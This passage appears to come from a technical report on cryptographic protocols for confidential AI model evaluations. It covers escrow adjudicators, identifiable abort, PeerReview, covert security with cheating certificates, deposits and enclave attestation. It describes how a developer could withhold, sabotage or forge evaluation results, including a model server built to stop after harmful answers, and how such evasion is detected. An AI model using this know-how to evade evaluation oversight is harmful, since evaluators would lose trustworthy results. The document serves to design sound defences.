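Suppose the developer stops responding after step 5. On the tenth day, the evaluator sends the adjudicator the escrow, the enclave's statement and a copy of its own receipt. The adjudicator checks the label and the date, opens the escrow and returns the developer's share, 38. The evaluator adds its own share, 85, to get the key, 23, and subtracts the key from 84 to get the score.

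The adjudicator records the run as resolved and keeps the receipt. If the developer reappears, even after the deadline, it can present its own escrow and get 85. The adjudicator has then seen both shares and can work out the key, but it has never held 84. The labels should not contain a plain hash of the encrypted score, because an adjudicator who knew the key could encrypt every possible score and look for a matching hash.

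The adjudicator must not open the escrow for a developer who lacks the evaluator's receipt. Otherwise, a developer could block the message in step 4, take its own escrow to the adjudicator and read the score alone. The receipt rule leaves a developer who blocks that message with an encrypted score it cannot open.

This design has a deadline instead of an abort request. An abort request would let the developer cancel at any time before the evaluator reached the adjudicator, which is risky if the main worry is a developer hiding a failure. But a deadline lets the evaluator delay its receipt until the last day, which gives it the same choice as a party that holds back its half of a release token. A shorter deadline limits this delay. The developer should also send its share early enough to reach the adjudicator before the deadline if the evaluator doesn't reply.

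### A corrupt adjudicator

A corrupt adjudicator cannot read or change the score on its own, but it can ignore the evaluator's request. It can also collude with the developer, who after step 3 has the encrypted score, its own share and the escrow containing the other share. The adjudicator can secretly open that escrow before the message in step 4 leaves the machine. The developer can then read the score and crash the enclave if the score is bad.

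Garay and colleagues offer a version of their protocol that makes a dishonest third party accountable. A signature converted by the third party looks different from the signer's own, so a contract with a converted signature, together with a notice that the exchange was aborted, proves that the third party cheated. This works because a contract is useful only when someone shows it, but a developer can benefit from a score just by reading it, and an adjudicator who secretly helps leaves no document behind.

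The parties can make such collusion harder by dividing the adjudicator's key among several bodies. If any three of five bodies can together open an escrow, a cheating party needs three accomplices, and disputes can still be resolved with two bodies offline. Asokan and colleagues point out that dividing the role is more practical when the third party rarely has to act.

The bodies have to agree on each outcome before any of them helps to open an escrow. Suppose they act separately and one of the five is corrupt. The evaluator's request reaches two honest bodies just before the deadline and the other two just after it. Only the first two help, but three are needed. The developer then asks for the evaluator's share. The same two bodies help because they have the evaluator's receipt on record, and the corrupt body joins them. Only the developer can now read the score. A shared ledger that records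 the first valid request would prevent this, provided that each body checked it before acting.

An adjudicator that handles many evaluations needs a protocol designed for many users. *Optimistic Fair Exchange in a Multi-user Setting*, by Dodis, Lee and Yum, presents a scheme that is provably secure for a single pair of users but can be broken when others take part. Naming the run and both parties in the label prevents the simplest confusion, in which someone presents an escrow from one evaluation as part of another.

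No adjudicator can help if the developer and the evaluator agree to withhold the score, since neither will ask for a resolution. Outsiders would need the public record of the run to notice that a result is missing.

### A cut network or a dead enclave

Asokan and colleagues assume that an attacker can delay a party's messages to the third party but cannot block them forever. A delay does no lasting damage when there is no deadline, but the evaluation design has one, so an attacker who cuts off the evaluator for two weeks can destroy the result.

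The evaluator can prepare for this. An escrowed key is only a few hundred bytes, so a courier could deliver the request on a memory stick or a sheet of paper. The agreement could also extend the deadline by the length of any outage at the adjudicator. A longer deadline gives more protection but also lets the evaluator delay its receipt for longer.

If the host kills the enclave before it sends the message in step 4, the adjudicator cannot help, because the evaluator has no encrypted score, share or escrow to present. The developer cannot read the score either. Timed release, which needs no adjudicator, fails in the same case. The parties still need a neutral host, or a logged start and an agreed rule for unfinished runs.

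### Rivals with no common adjudicator

Two rival governments may find no adjudicator that both trust. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) prove that fair exchange has no solution unless the participants can identify a process that they all trust in advance. Their model already assumes bounded message delays, so a more reliable network would not help.

If each rival appoints an adjudicator, the exchange can still fail. If opening an escrow takes both adjudicators, the one loyal to the silent party can refuse. If either one is enough, the developer's adjudicator can secretly open the evaluator's share. Adding a third adjudicator and letting any two of the three act could break the tie. But if the first two are loyal to their own sides, the outcome depends on the third, so the rivals again need someone they both trust.

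*Decentralized Fair Exchange with Advertising* (2025) describes using a blockchain as the arbiter, which could suit rivals who trust no single organisation. Lohr, Peldszus and colleagues warn of high transaction fees and long waits, but these should matter little for one evaluation result. The larger problem is that anyone can read a public blockchain, so it cannot hold the private key that opens an escrow. The rivals would have to use enclaves that open the score after a public posting, or divide the key among a committee that both sides accept.

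Otherwise the developer and the evaluator can accept a small chance of unfairness. A cheater then has to guess a secret round, as in the partially fair protocols. In the protocol of Avoine and colleagues, secure chips send dummy messages for a random number of rounds before they agree to release the items. A host that drops one of these messages cancels the exchange for everyone. The same protocol is completely fair if a majority of the hosts are honest. If the developer and the evaluator add one more host, it must be a machine that neither of them can corrupt, and it has to take part in every exchange.

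## Identifiable abort, PeerReview and blame for a failed run

If an enclave stops before it produces a score, an adjudicator has no exchange to complete. The developer and the evaluator can only try to find out who or what stopped the run, and decide whether to start again. Cryptographers study the problem of finding out who stopped a run as identifiable abort. A cheater can still end a protocol with this property, but doing so reveals the cheater's identity.

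*Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort* (Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas, 2014) defines the property using an imagined trusted party. A cheater can make the trusted party abort only by naming a corrupt party, and the trusted party passes that name to everyone. The honest parties therefore all blame the same corrupt party. As under ordinary security with abort, the cheater may still see its own output before aborting.

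### Proving every message

The construction of Ishai and colleagues works as follows.

1. Before the parties have their inputs, a trusted dealer gives each of them random strings, with signatures that the party cannot forge.
2. Each party commits to its input by masking it with one of its strings and broadcasting the result.
3. Each party broadcasts every later message together with a zero-knowledge proof that the message follows from its committed input, its strings and the earlier messages.
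4. If a proof fails or does not arrive, everyone stops and blames the sender.

The sender proves a claim by simulating a group of servers that jointly check it, writing down what each server would see, and committing to these records. The other parties choose some of the records at random, too few to reveal the secret, and the sender opens them. A false claim leaves contradictions among the records, and the random selection almost certainly exposes one.

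The parties can also replace the dealer and generate the random strings together. They commit to their random choices and run an ordinary protocol. If it fails, they can open all the choices and replay the protocol to see who deviated, because they have no secrets to protect at this stage. A cheater might wait to see its strings before aborting, so the protocol first hands out signed shares of the strings, and anyone who later withholds a share is identified.

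An evaluation could borrow this idea by rehearsing on the same machine with a public model and public questions. If the rehearsal crashes, both sides can read every log because nothing in the rehearsal is secret. A rehearsal would miss crashes that depend on the real model or questions, but it could remove many innocent causes before the real run.

### Two parties, two accusations

With two parties, identifiable abort adds almost nothing to an ordinary abort. If the protocol fails, an honest evaluator knows that it followed the rules, so it can already conclude that the developer is at fault. But it still needs evidence to show a regulator, who can't tell which party is lying when each blames the other.

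In *SLIDE* (2026), a protocol for shuffling data that several parties hold in shares, a failed check exposes either a corrupt party or a "disputing pair", two parties who contradict each other. At least one of them must be lying, which narrows the search in a large group but not in a two-party evaluation, where the pair includes everyone.

Signatures help if the accusation concerns a message that somebody sent. In *TAPAS* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2026), two servers add up data from many clients. In an earlier system, an honest server could not tell whether a client had sent bad data or the other server had falsely reported a failed check. The participants in TAPAS sign what they hold before the servers combine the data, so a later deviation is evidence against whoever made it. Similarly, an evaluation enclave could sign a refusal if the developer uploaded weights that did not match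 its commitment. But if the developer uploads nothing, there is no signature to examine.

### Evidence for outsiders

Public identifiability means that people who took no part in a computation can work out who cheated. Baum, Orsini and Scholl's *Efficient Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort* (2016) made it much more efficient for the participants to identify a cheater, using signatures that stay valid when the parties do arithmetic on the signed values. *Efficient Constant-Round MPC with Identifiable Abort and Public Verifiability*, by Baum, Orsini and colleagues, later added a public bulletin board with values that anyone can use to confirm the output or identify a cheater. In a two-party protocol run this way, the regulator can read the board and check whose message was wrong.

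Baum and colleagues expect their commitments to add two to three times the communication of one of the protocol's main steps. That overhead would be practical for comparing a score with a secret pass mark, but not for running a large AI model.

Some protocols identify a cheater by opening secrets, which is unacceptable in an evaluation. In *Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort from Vindicating Release*, Cohen, Doerner and colleagues (2023) set out to reduce the high overhead of identifying cheaters. According to Northeastern University's summary of the paper, their method selectively reveals committed inputs, which in an evaluation are the weights and the questions.

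A neutral third party can check accusations instead. Rivinius, Reisert and colleagues (2022), in *Publicly Accountable Robust Multi-Party Computation*, aimed to let everyone identify a malicious party and hold it accountable. Wang, Dani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference*, extend that work with a third party that follows its instructions but may try to learn about the data. Several servers compute on shares of a client's data. A server that detects cheating sends an accusation to the third party, which checks it against the accused server's commitments. If the accusation is correct, the third party publishes a key that lets the other servers recover the cheating server's share and continue without a restart.

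The method tolerates up to n − 2 cheaters among n servers, so with two servers it tolerates none. Recovering one server's share would give the other server the whole secret. The same would happen in an evaluation if an adjudicator punished a silent developer by giving its secrets to the evaluator.

Public identification is more useful within a committee of adjudicators that share a key. *LaTSEC* (2026) describes a signature that several signers produce together. If the combined signature fails, the algorithm checks each contribution and lists the faulty ones. The proof shows that the list contains only corrupt signers. A committee member who spoiled a ruling with a faulty contribution therefore could not shift the blame to an honest colleague.

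### How PeerReview separates proof from suspicion

*PeerReview: Practical accountability for distributed systems* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) presents a system that collects evidence against faulty machines in ordinary networked software. In the setting it describes, each administrator controls only their own machines, may compete with the others in business, and may be reluctant to share information.

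1. Each machine logs the messages it sends and receives. Every entry has a hash that also covers the previous hash, so altering an old entry changes all the later ones.
2. The sender of a message attaches its signature on its latest hash. The recipient logs the message and returns an acknowledgement with a signature on its own latest hash. Each side can now prove that the other logged the message.
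3. Other machines, called witnesses, collect these signatures and request the log entries between them. If a machine keeps two versions of its log, neither can match all the signatures.
4. The witnesses replay the logged inputs through a reference copy of the software. If the outputs differ from those in the log, the signed log proves a fault.

When PeerReview has such proof, which anyone can check, it marks the machine as exposed. If a machine fails to acknowledge a message or answer a witness, PeerReview marks it only as suspected. The witnesses forward the unanswered message, and the machine can clear itself by responding. PeerReview guarantees that a correct machine is never exposed and never stays suspected forever, assuming that messages between correct machines eventually arrive and that correct software always gives the same output for the same inputs.

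The evaluator could act as a witness against the developer, because anyone can check a proof without trusting whoever found it. To accept a suspicion, though, an outsider would have to believe the evaluator's claim that the developer never answered.

Because witnesses in PeerReview see everything they replay, Haeberlen and colleagues advise leaving any software that handles cryptographic keys or unencrypted private data out of the replay. In an evaluation, that would exclude the model and the questions, so ordinary witnesses could check the approvals and the release of the score but not the answers.

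### Tests and overhead

Haeberlen and colleagues tried PeerReview on a network file server, a peer-to-peer email service and a video-streaming network. In the email test, three machines that stored the copies of an object falsely replied that it did not exist. PeerReview exposed them after their first false reply, and the system restored the copies from its archive.

In the streaming test, one of 100 clients received the video but avoided passing it on. In one version, it forwarded data only when its witnesses demanded it. It still received most of the video on time but sent more traffic than an honest client. In the other version, it forwarded nothing, and the other clients stopped serving it. The streaming network cuts off suspected and exposed clients alike. Cutting clients off seems reasonable when they can return by answering their witnesses, but a public finding that a company sabotaged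 an evaluation is much harder to undo.

PeerReview's overhead depended on the application. An empty request to the file server took 1.6 milliseconds instead of 0.08, mostly because of the signatures. With two witnesses per server, throughput fell to about a third, because each server also had to replay the work of two others. With five witnesses, an email machine's average traffic rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second, and its log grew by 14.4 megabytes an hour. An evaluation exchanges few messages outside the enclave, so logging them would add almost no delay, but each full replay of the model's work would take about as much computation as the original run.

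Replay also uncovered timing bugs in the email software, which typically appeared in either the original run or the replay but not both. A mismatch can therefore come from an unintentional bug, and an adjudicator should rule this out before calling the mismatch cheating.

### Never sent or never delivered

Suppose the developer has to approve a run by noon and the evaluator says it received no approval. The developer may not have sent one, the network may have lost it, or the evaluator may be lying. The developer can produce a signed approval later, but it could have written that approval after the deadline. Ishai and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that every message arrives before the next round, so a missing message always counts against the sender. On a real network, where messages can be late or lost, PeerReview can only mark a silent party as suspected.

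A shared relay removes part of the ambiguity. Haeberlen and colleagues describe FullReview, a simplified version of their system in which a trusted entity forwards every message to everyone in the same order. An evaluation could use a public log in this way. The developer would then have to post its approval to the log by noon, rather than deliver it to the evaluator. The log would show whether it had done so, and the evaluator could not deny a posted approval.

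The developer could still claim that its connection failed or that the log rejected the entry. The parties can weaken this excuse by naming several logs, allowing delivery by courier as a fallback, and agreeing beforehand that the sender bears the risk of delay.

In *Accountable Liveness*, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2025) prove a limit on assigning blame for silence in networks of machines that jointly maintain a record. The machines can prove who caused a stall only if fewer than half of them are dishonest and the network is unreliable less than half the time. If an honest minority could convict a silent majority, a dishonest minority could use the same procedure to frame honest machines. The theorem does not cover two-party evaluations directly, but the reasoning carries over, because one cheater is half of the parties and an evaluator could invent any evidence of silence that rests on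 its word alone.

The simplest version of their method divides time into periods. In each period, every machine reports which others failed to do their part. A machine is guilty if a majority blames it in a majority of the periods. The developer, the evaluator and three neutral bodies could apply this rule to a host, as long as at most two of the five were dishonest. The rule suits a host that stays silent for days, but is of little use for one that crashes once and comes back.

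### A run that dies at 80%

Suppose the developer hosts an enclave that should send 1,000 questions in ten hours. Its regular heartbeats reach the log for eight hours and then stop. The possible explanations below are based on how enclave machines generally work.

| Possible cause | Records that could identify it | Who controls them |
|---|---|---|
| The host ended the enclave or cut its power | Commands to the virtual machine software; the server's power log | The host |
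| The building lost power | Electricity meters; failures of neighbouring machines | The building's operator, the electricity company, other customers |
| The network failed or the host blocked it | Connection records; later messages from the same enclave | The host, the network company, the log's operator |
| The GPU driver failed | An error report from the enclave; the GPU's error codes | The enclave, if its report gets out; otherwise the host |
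| The memory had an error | The hardware error log | The host |
| The evaluator's code had a bug | An error report from the enclave; a repeat with the same inputs | The enclave; whoever runs the repeat |
| The developer built its model server to fail | A repeat with the same inputs; the server's source code | Whoever runs the repeat; the developer |

The host controls most of these records and may be able to edit them, and signing them does not solve this. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. A secure log can prove what the station reported, but not how hard the wind blew. Similarly, a host's signed statement that the power failed does not prove that it did.

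In Trask and colleagues' 2026 pilot, Google would have held most of the records about a crash. If the parties cannot find a neutral host, their host could send its power and hardware logs to an outside body throughout the run. The host could still send false entries, but it could no longer rewrite the preceding eight hours of logs to fit an excuse.

The enclave can provide some evidence of its own. If it loses its connection, it should keep running and trying to reconnect. Its signing key is lost when it shuts down, so a later message signed with the same key proves that the enclave kept running and only the connection failed. If no such message arrives, the enclave may have shut down or the host may still be blocking it.

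A small supervising program inside the enclave could also watch the model server and the grading code. If either stopped, the supervisor would sign a short report, such as "model server exited", and send it to the log. The report should leave out the question and the answer because they could hint at the score. The host could block the report but not forge it. A report of a GPU failure would not clear the host, because the host controls the devices attached to the enclave and might be able to cause the failure.

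The hardest case is a model server that deliberately stops after a certain number of harmful answers. The supervisor would report only that the server had exited, and a repeat with the same inputs would stop at the same question, as it would with an accidental bug. An adjudicator would have to read the server's code, or test the server in an enclave on other questions, to see whether the failures follow harmful answers.

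### Identify, then rerun

In larger groups, the usual remedy is to expel the cheater and start again. Cohen and colleagues explain that with t cheaters, the computation succeeds after at most t + 1 attempts, because each failure removes one of them. This improves on most protocols, in which an attacker can force one abort after another, according to the survey *SoK* (2025).

Expelling cheaters makes the result fair only if most parties are honest. An honest majority can first compute the result in shares that the cheaters cannot read, so the cheaters learn nothing by aborting. Without an honest majority, a cheater in a coin toss can abort when it sees tails, accept expulsion and get heads 75% of the time, as Alice does in Blum's protocol. In an evaluation, expelling the developer also removes the model, so the parties can only rerun with the same two participants.

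Each attempt can leak information. The host gets another chance to measure timing, and averaging four independent measurements halves the random noise. If every attempt uses new questions, the developer's uninspected code processes more of the evaluator's secret questions. An evaluator who receives answers during the run keeps the first 800 answers when the run fails, and could gain by crashing the run and asking for another one. The enclave should therefore release nothing until the run ends.

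Neither side should be free to decide whether to restart. A developer would ask for another attempt if they thought the first 800 answers went well and decline if they thought the answers went badly. The parties could agree beforehand that a failed run restarts automatically within two days, on a neutral machine if possible, with at most three attempts. They would also need to agree on what happens if all three fail.

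Fixing the inputs removes most of the benefit of crashing a run. Before the first attempt, the parties commit to the weights, the questions, the code and the settings. Each also commits to a random string and gives it to the enclave, which combines the two strings into a seed for all the random choices. Neither side can predict or control the seed if the other chose its string at random. Every attempt uses the same two strings.

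If everything is fixed, five attempts give a weak model no better chance of a pass than one. Small differences between attempts may remain because GPUs can round the same calculation differently. For a model that answers about half of 500 freshly drawn questions correctly, the best of five scores is on average about 2.6 points higher than a single score. If fixed inputs reduce the typical variation between attempts to 0.2 points, that advantage falls to about 0.2 points.

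Fixed inputs also help diagnose the crash. If the second attempt stops at the same question, the software is probably at fault. If it finishes, the cause is more likely to be the hardware, the network, the host or chance.

A software fault has to be repaired, and the developer could use the repair to make the model more cautious. To detect this, the enclave could post a hash of the answers so far after every hundred questions, masked with a key derived from both parties' random strings. Before continuing, the repaired version would have to reproduce the hashes already posted. This works only if the computation is exactly repeatable, since one changed word gives a different hash. If it is not, both sides should approve the repair, and the enclave could compare the new answers with the old ones if it had saved an encrypted copy of them.

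A rerun with a fixed seed also repeats any unlucky random choices. If the parties think one set of random choices is too unreliable, they can plan several sets in advance and average all the scores, so neither side needs a crash to get a second sample.

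## Covert security with publicly checkable proof of cheating

Protocols that require parties to prove every message correct can identify a cheater, but the proofs take a lot of computation. Covert security avoids most of that work by checking a random sample. Cheating sometimes succeeds, but the other side detects each attempt with at least a stated probability, called the deterrence factor and written d below. Aumann and Lindell introduced the idea in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* in 2007 for companies and governments that would cheat if nobody noticed but can't risk the embarrassment of exposure.

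In the strongest of the three definitions, a cheater may send the imagined trusted party the word "cheat" instead of an input. With probability d, the trusted party tells the honest side about the attempt, and the cheater learns nothing. Otherwise, the cheater receives the honest side's secret input and chooses its output. In an evaluation, a developer that cheated undetected would get all the questions and could choose its own score. But it has to decide whether to cheat before it learns anything, so it cannot wait and cheat only when the score is bad.

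Aumann and Lindell's basic definition lets a protocol treat a party that stops halfway as a cheater. They argue that an honest party can save its data and messages to disk, restart after a crash and continue, so a permanent failure at a critical moment would look suspicious. This argument is weaker for enclaves, where restoring saved state creates a risk of rollback. A stricter version of the definition never counts an honest crash as cheating.

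### Opening every copy but one

Suppose a developer has a score, an evaluator has a secret pass mark, and they want to know only whether the model passed. In Andrew Yao's method, the developer prepares a garbled circuit, an encrypted program with two random keys for each input bit, one for 0 and one for 1. Anyone with one key per bit can run the program once but cannot tell what the other side's bits are. The developer gives the evaluator the keys for its score. The evaluator gets the keys for its pass mark by oblivious transfer, so the developer does not learn which keys the evaluator took.

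The evaluator cannot read the garbled circuit, so the developer could send one that always outputs "pass". Cut-and-choose guards against this. The developer makes several copies with different random keys, and the evaluator picks one at random to run and has the developer open the others. The opened copies never receive real inputs, so opening them reveals nothing private. If one of ℓ copies is bad, the evaluator misses it only by choosing to run it, which happens with probability 1/ℓ. The deterrence factor is therefore 1/2 with two copies and 9/10 with ten.

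The developer could also tamper with the keys. It might supply a working key for 0 and a useless one for 1 at some position in the pass mark. If the evaluator's program then fails, the developer knows that the bit was 1. To prevent this, the evaluator replaces each bit with m random bits whose exclusive-or equals the real one. Guessing a real bit now means guessing all m, and the combined deterrence factor is

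d = (1 − 1/ℓ) × (1 − 2¹⁻ᵐ).

Three copies and three-way splitting give 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2.

### Signing before the choice is known

Under ordinary covert security, an evaluator that catches the developer cheating cannot prove it to others, because the evaluator could have fabricated the whole exchange. Asharov and Orlandi's *Calling out Cheaters* (2012) pointed out that this leaves a powerful company with little to fear from a smaller partner. The paper added a cheating certificate, which anyone can check without interacting with either party. The victim can send it to an adjudicator or post it on a public "wall of shame".

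The developer must sign the incriminating material before it knows which copies the evaluator will check. Otherwise, even if both sides sign all their messages, the developer can stop replying when it learns that the evaluator is about to open a bad copy, leaving the evaluator with only an unanswered request. Asharov and Orlandi achieve this ordering with signed oblivious transfer, in which the receiver gets the sender's signature along with the chosen message.

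1. The developer registers a public signature key under its own name.
2. The evaluator splits its input bits and collects the matching keys for all the copies by signed transfer.
3. The developer sends the garbled copies and commitments to the keys for its own input, all signed.
4. The evaluator secretly chooses the copy it will run.
5. The developer prepares a package for each choice the evaluator could have made. The package for copy 2, for example, opens every copy except 2 and contains the developer's input keys for copy 2. A signed transfer delivers only the package that matches the evaluator's choice.
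6. The evaluator checks the opened copies. If they are all correct, it runs the remaining one. If not, it assembles a certificate.

The developer can quit before step 5, but it doesn't yet know whether the evaluator would catch it cheating. The transfer fails if the signature on any package is invalid, so the developer cannot sign only the packages that would hide its cheating. Each signature also covers the package's number, which prevents the developer from answering one choice with material meant for another.

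### What the adjudicator sees

If the developer built a bad copy, the certificate contains that copy, the random values used to build it and the developer's signature. The adjudicator rebuilds the copy from the random values and compares the result with the agreed program. Other certificates show a commitment that does not match its opening, or a signed key that fails to unlock the circuit.

None of this reveals the evaluator's pass mark, because the opened copies contain no real inputs and the evaluator's keys correspond to randomly split bits. Asharov and Orlandi make the requirement exact by assuming that the cheater also receives the certificate. They show that the cheater could have simulated the certificate knowing only that the other side had caught it cheating.

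They also describe a simpler design that fails this test. The accuser encrypts its input under its own key early in the protocol and must later publish that key to prove its accusation, which lets the cheater decrypt the input. A dishonest accuser might also construct a different key that makes an honest party's signed message look illegal.

In the protocol with signed transfer, an evaluator can frame an honest developer only by producing the developer's signature on a faulty message, which an honest developer never signs. Each signed message also names the parties, the run and the message's purpose, so an evaluator cannot combine pieces from different runs into a false accusation. Asharov and Orlandi prove that framing is as hard as forging a signature. The developer must still keep its signing key safe, because anyone who steals it can sign a faulty circuit in the developer's name.

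The certificates can prove cheating by only one of the two parties. The evaluator, which runs the circuit, cannot cheat in this way and can only quit. Neither party gets a certificate if the other stops responding.

### Smaller certificates and more parties

Early certificates were too large for some uses. *Covert Security with Public Verifiability* (Hong, Katz and colleagues, 2018) puts their size at no less than 128 bits per gate of the circuit at a standard security level, or about 16 megabytes for a million gates. The paper's own protocol produces 354-byte certificates regardless of circuit size. At d = 1/2, it runs only 20–40% slower than the best protocols that assume both sides follow the rules.

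To save space, the developer derives all its random choices in each copy from a short number, called a seed. The evaluator obliviously learns the seeds of every copy except the one it will run. It can then recompute everything the developer should have sent in the checked copies, including the input keys. This also exposes tampered keys, so splitting the bits is unnecessary and two copies are enough for d = 1/2. The evaluator commits to its own seeds in advance, and the developer signs those commitments along with hashes of the messages. The adjudicator can therefore replay both sides of the exchange and reject an accusation if the evaluator deviated.

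With more than two parties, each can choose its own copies to check, but there must be at least one copy that no one opens. According to Faust, Hazay and colleagues, in *Generic Compiler for Publicly Verifiable Covert Multi-Party Computation*, this reduced the deterrence factor of an earlier design to about (t − 1)/(nt) for n parties and t copies. With five parties and five copies, the chance of catching a cheater would be 16%. In their 2021 method, everyone checks the same copies, which raises the deterrence factor to (t − 1)/t, or 80% with five copies.

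When the parties jointly choose which copies to check, a cheater might again quit once it learns that the others are about to open its bad copy. Faust and colleagues put the choice and the seeds of the checked copies into a time-lock puzzle. All the parties sign the puzzle and the record of their messages before anyone can solve the puzzle. If one of them then quits, the others solve it and build the certificate without that party's help. The puzzle has to hold for only slightly longer than two rounds of messages, so solving it should be quick. The solver attaches a short proof so that the adjudicator doesn't have to repeat the work.

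The method applies only to computations without private inputs, such as preparing garbled circuits for later use. It also does not identify a party that simply quits. *Efficient Compiler to Covert Security with Public Verifiability* describes an alternative that avoids time-lock puzzles but needs more than two parties and an honest majority.

### How large a deposit deters cheating

Certificates make it possible to fine a cheater automatically. Hong and colleagues suggest that the parties sign a contract listing the penalties, or use a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules. Each party pays a deposit before the run and loses it if someone produces a valid certificate against that party. Later researchers call this combination financially backed covert security.

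The size of the deposit follows from a calculation by Asharov and Orlandi. Count the honest outcome as 0. Suppose a successful cheat is worth G to the developer, and a detected one gains it nothing and costs it the deposit, B. Cheating then has an expected value of

(1 − d)G − dB,

which is negative when

B > G(1 − d)/d.

If a false pass is worth $10 million, the deposit must exceed $10 million at d = 0.5 but only about $1.1 million at d = 0.9. When the deterrence factor comes from opening all but one of ℓ copies, the formula reduces to B > G/(ℓ − 1), so the parties can lower the required deposit by computing more copies.

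Each run needs its own deposit. Suppose a developer takes part in ten runs at once, with d = 0.5 and a single deposit of slightly more than $10 million. If it cheats in all ten, it can expect to succeed in five and gain $50 million, but it can lose the deposit only once.

The formula also assumes that every detected cheat leads to a penalty. If an adjudicator accepts only 60% of valid certificates, a deterrence factor of 0.9 falls to 0.54 in practice, and the required deposit rises from $1.1 million to $8.5 million.

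### Paying for silence

Deposits can also penalise a party that withholds a result. In 2014 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues showed how to do this with Bitcoin. A party commits to a secret and locks up a deposit, which it recovers by revealing the secret before a deadline. Otherwise the money goes to the other party. The same year, Iddo Bentov and Ranjit Kumaresan showed how to apply such penalties to general joint computations.

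Suppose an enclave has given each side the encrypted score, half of the key and a hash of the other half. Bentov and Kumaresan's approach would then work as follows.

1. The evaluator deposits $10 million, which the developer can collect by posting both halves of the key before Friday.
2. The developer deposits $10 million, which the evaluator can collect by posting its own half before Wednesday.
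3. The evaluator posts its half and takes the developer's $10 million. The developer can now read the score.
4. The developer posts both halves and takes the evaluator's $10 million. The evaluator can now read the score too.

If both cooperate, neither gains or loses money. If the developer sees a bad score and stays silent after step 3, the evaluator keeps the developer's $10 million and gets its own deposit back on Friday. If the evaluator never posts its half, nobody sees the score and both get their money back. The developer could post first instead, but it could then withdraw without penalty whenever it expected a bad score.

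The deposit formula for cheating doesn't work when a developer withholds a score. A developer gains nothing from a bad circuit that the evaluator detects, but it keeps its gain G from withholding a score even if everyone knows it is responsible, because the score stays hidden. It loses the deposit B only if an adjudicator blames it, which happens with probability d, so the deposit deters withholding only if dB > G, or B > G/d.

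| Chance of a penalty, d | Deposit needed if detection stops the cheat | Deposit needed if the result stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $10 million | $20 million |
| 0.8 | $2.5 million | $12.5 million |
| 0.9 | $1.1 million | $11.1 million |
| 0.99 | $101,000 | $10.1 million |

The table assumes G = $10 million. Better detection makes the deposit against a false pass very small, but the deposit against withholding must be at least the value of the secret. With key halves on a public blockchain, d is close to 1, since anyone can see whether the developer posted in time. d is much lower when a run crashes, because the cause is often unclear. The parties could agree that the host always pays for a crash, but if 2% of runs crash innocently, an honest host with a $10 million deposit would lose $200,000 per run on average.

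*PrivaDE* (Wong, Torkamani and colleagues, 2026) applies deposits to a problem similar to evaluation. A model owner and a data owner jointly compute how useful the data would be for training the model, and a smart contract takes money from a party that stops cooperating. The joint computation takes under 15 minutes even for models with millions of parameters. To reach that speed, the model owner reveals a middle section of the model and can first replace the whole model with a smaller imitation. A developer of a leading model would probably refuse to reveal part of it, and testing an imitation might miss what the evaluator is looking for.

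### Results worth more than any deposit

Aumann and Lindell accept that some parties will weigh the risk of exposure against the benefit of cheating. That benefit could be very large for a leading AI laboratory or a state. If a failed safety test would delay a product worth $5 billion, the deposit against withholding would have to exceed $5 billion. A government that regards a model's abilities as a military secret may not put a price on them.

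Large deposits also favour the richer side. In the exchange of key halves, the evaluator has to match the developer's deposit, and a small institute could hardly afford even $10 million. If the deposit were smaller, a wealthy developer could choose to forfeit it to keep a bad score secret.

For such parties, reducing G seems more promising than raising B. If a regulator bars the launch of any model without a published score, withholding a failing score no longer saves the launch. The developer might still want to avoid the embarrassment, but a deposit could plausibly outweigh that. This requires an authority that the developer has to obey, and a state testing its own models may not answer to one.

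### Attestations as evidence

Cheating certificates suit small steps such as comparing a score with a pass mark. The test itself has to run in an enclave, whose signatures could serve as evidence. Attestation identifies the program, so the evaluator does not need to open spare copies. The program can also check every input instead of a sample, which brings d close to 1 for the violations it looks for.

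If the developer commits to one model and uploads another, the certificate would contain the developer's signed commitment, the developer's signature on the encrypted upload, and a statement from the enclave that the decrypted file has a different hash. The signature on the upload matters because the evaluator could otherwise send a false file in the developer's name. If the developer announces a score of 71 when the enclave computed 61, the certificate would need only the two signed scores and the run number. An adjudicator could check either case without seeing the weights or the questions, but a complaint about the grading would need some form of re-execution.

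*Airtnt* (Al-Bassam, Król and colleagues, 2018) describes a payment system based on enclave signatures, in which a customer rents computing time on a stranger's machine. The machine's enclave encrypts the result under a new key and attests to the key's hash. The owner gets paid by giving the key to a smart contract, and the customer can then decrypt the result. An owner who withholds the key loses the fee, but in an evaluation the fee for a few hours of computing would be trivial compared with the value of hiding a failure.

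In *Fair Marketplace for Secure Outsourced Computations* (Dang, Le Tien and Chang, 2018), the enclave measures the work done and authorises payment for that amount. The host can therefore be paid for part of a task that stops halfway, which is fair when the crash is innocent. An evaluation should not use this scheme if the host has an interest in the score, because the host could crash a run deliberately and still be paid for it.

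### Stolen attestation keys

In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that recovered attestation keys from enclave hardware. Anyone with such a key can sign a report for a run that never happened, and the signature will pass every check. A developer could forge a good score this way, and an evaluator could forge a statement that the developer uploaded the wrong model.

This removes the protection against framing that Asharov and Orlandi proved for their protocol, in which the incriminating signature has to be made with the accused party's own key. With an enclave, the signature comes from a chip that may be in the accuser's building. The signed commitment and upload still show that the developer took part, but the chip's signature is the adjudicator's only evidence of what the upload contained.

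A guilty developer facing a genuine certificate can also claim that the evaluator extracted the key, and the adjudicator may be unable to rule this out. If the two sides present different scores for the same run, both with valid signatures under the same chip's key, the adjudicator can tell that somebody has broken the enclave but not which score is genuine.

The parties can make such disputes less likely by naming the exact machine in their agreement and having a neutral operator host it. They could also post a hash of each signed statement to a transparency log during the run. An attacker who extracts the key later could still forge a statement but could not add its hash to the earlier record. The log does not help if the attacker had the key before the run began.

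Deposits increase the reward for forgery if the money goes to the accuser. If a $10 million penalty is payable to the evaluator, the evaluator could gain that amount by attacking the chip and forging evidence of cheating. When a penalty depends on an attestation, the parties should send the money to a third party with no stake in the outcome and reimburse the evaluator only for the cost of the run.

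## Refereed re-execution and enclave appeals for disputed results

When both sides have the score but one disputes it, that side may claim that the enclave did not run the agreed program faithfully, that it used the wrong inputs, or that the grader judged the answers badly. The adjudicator needs different evidence for each claim.

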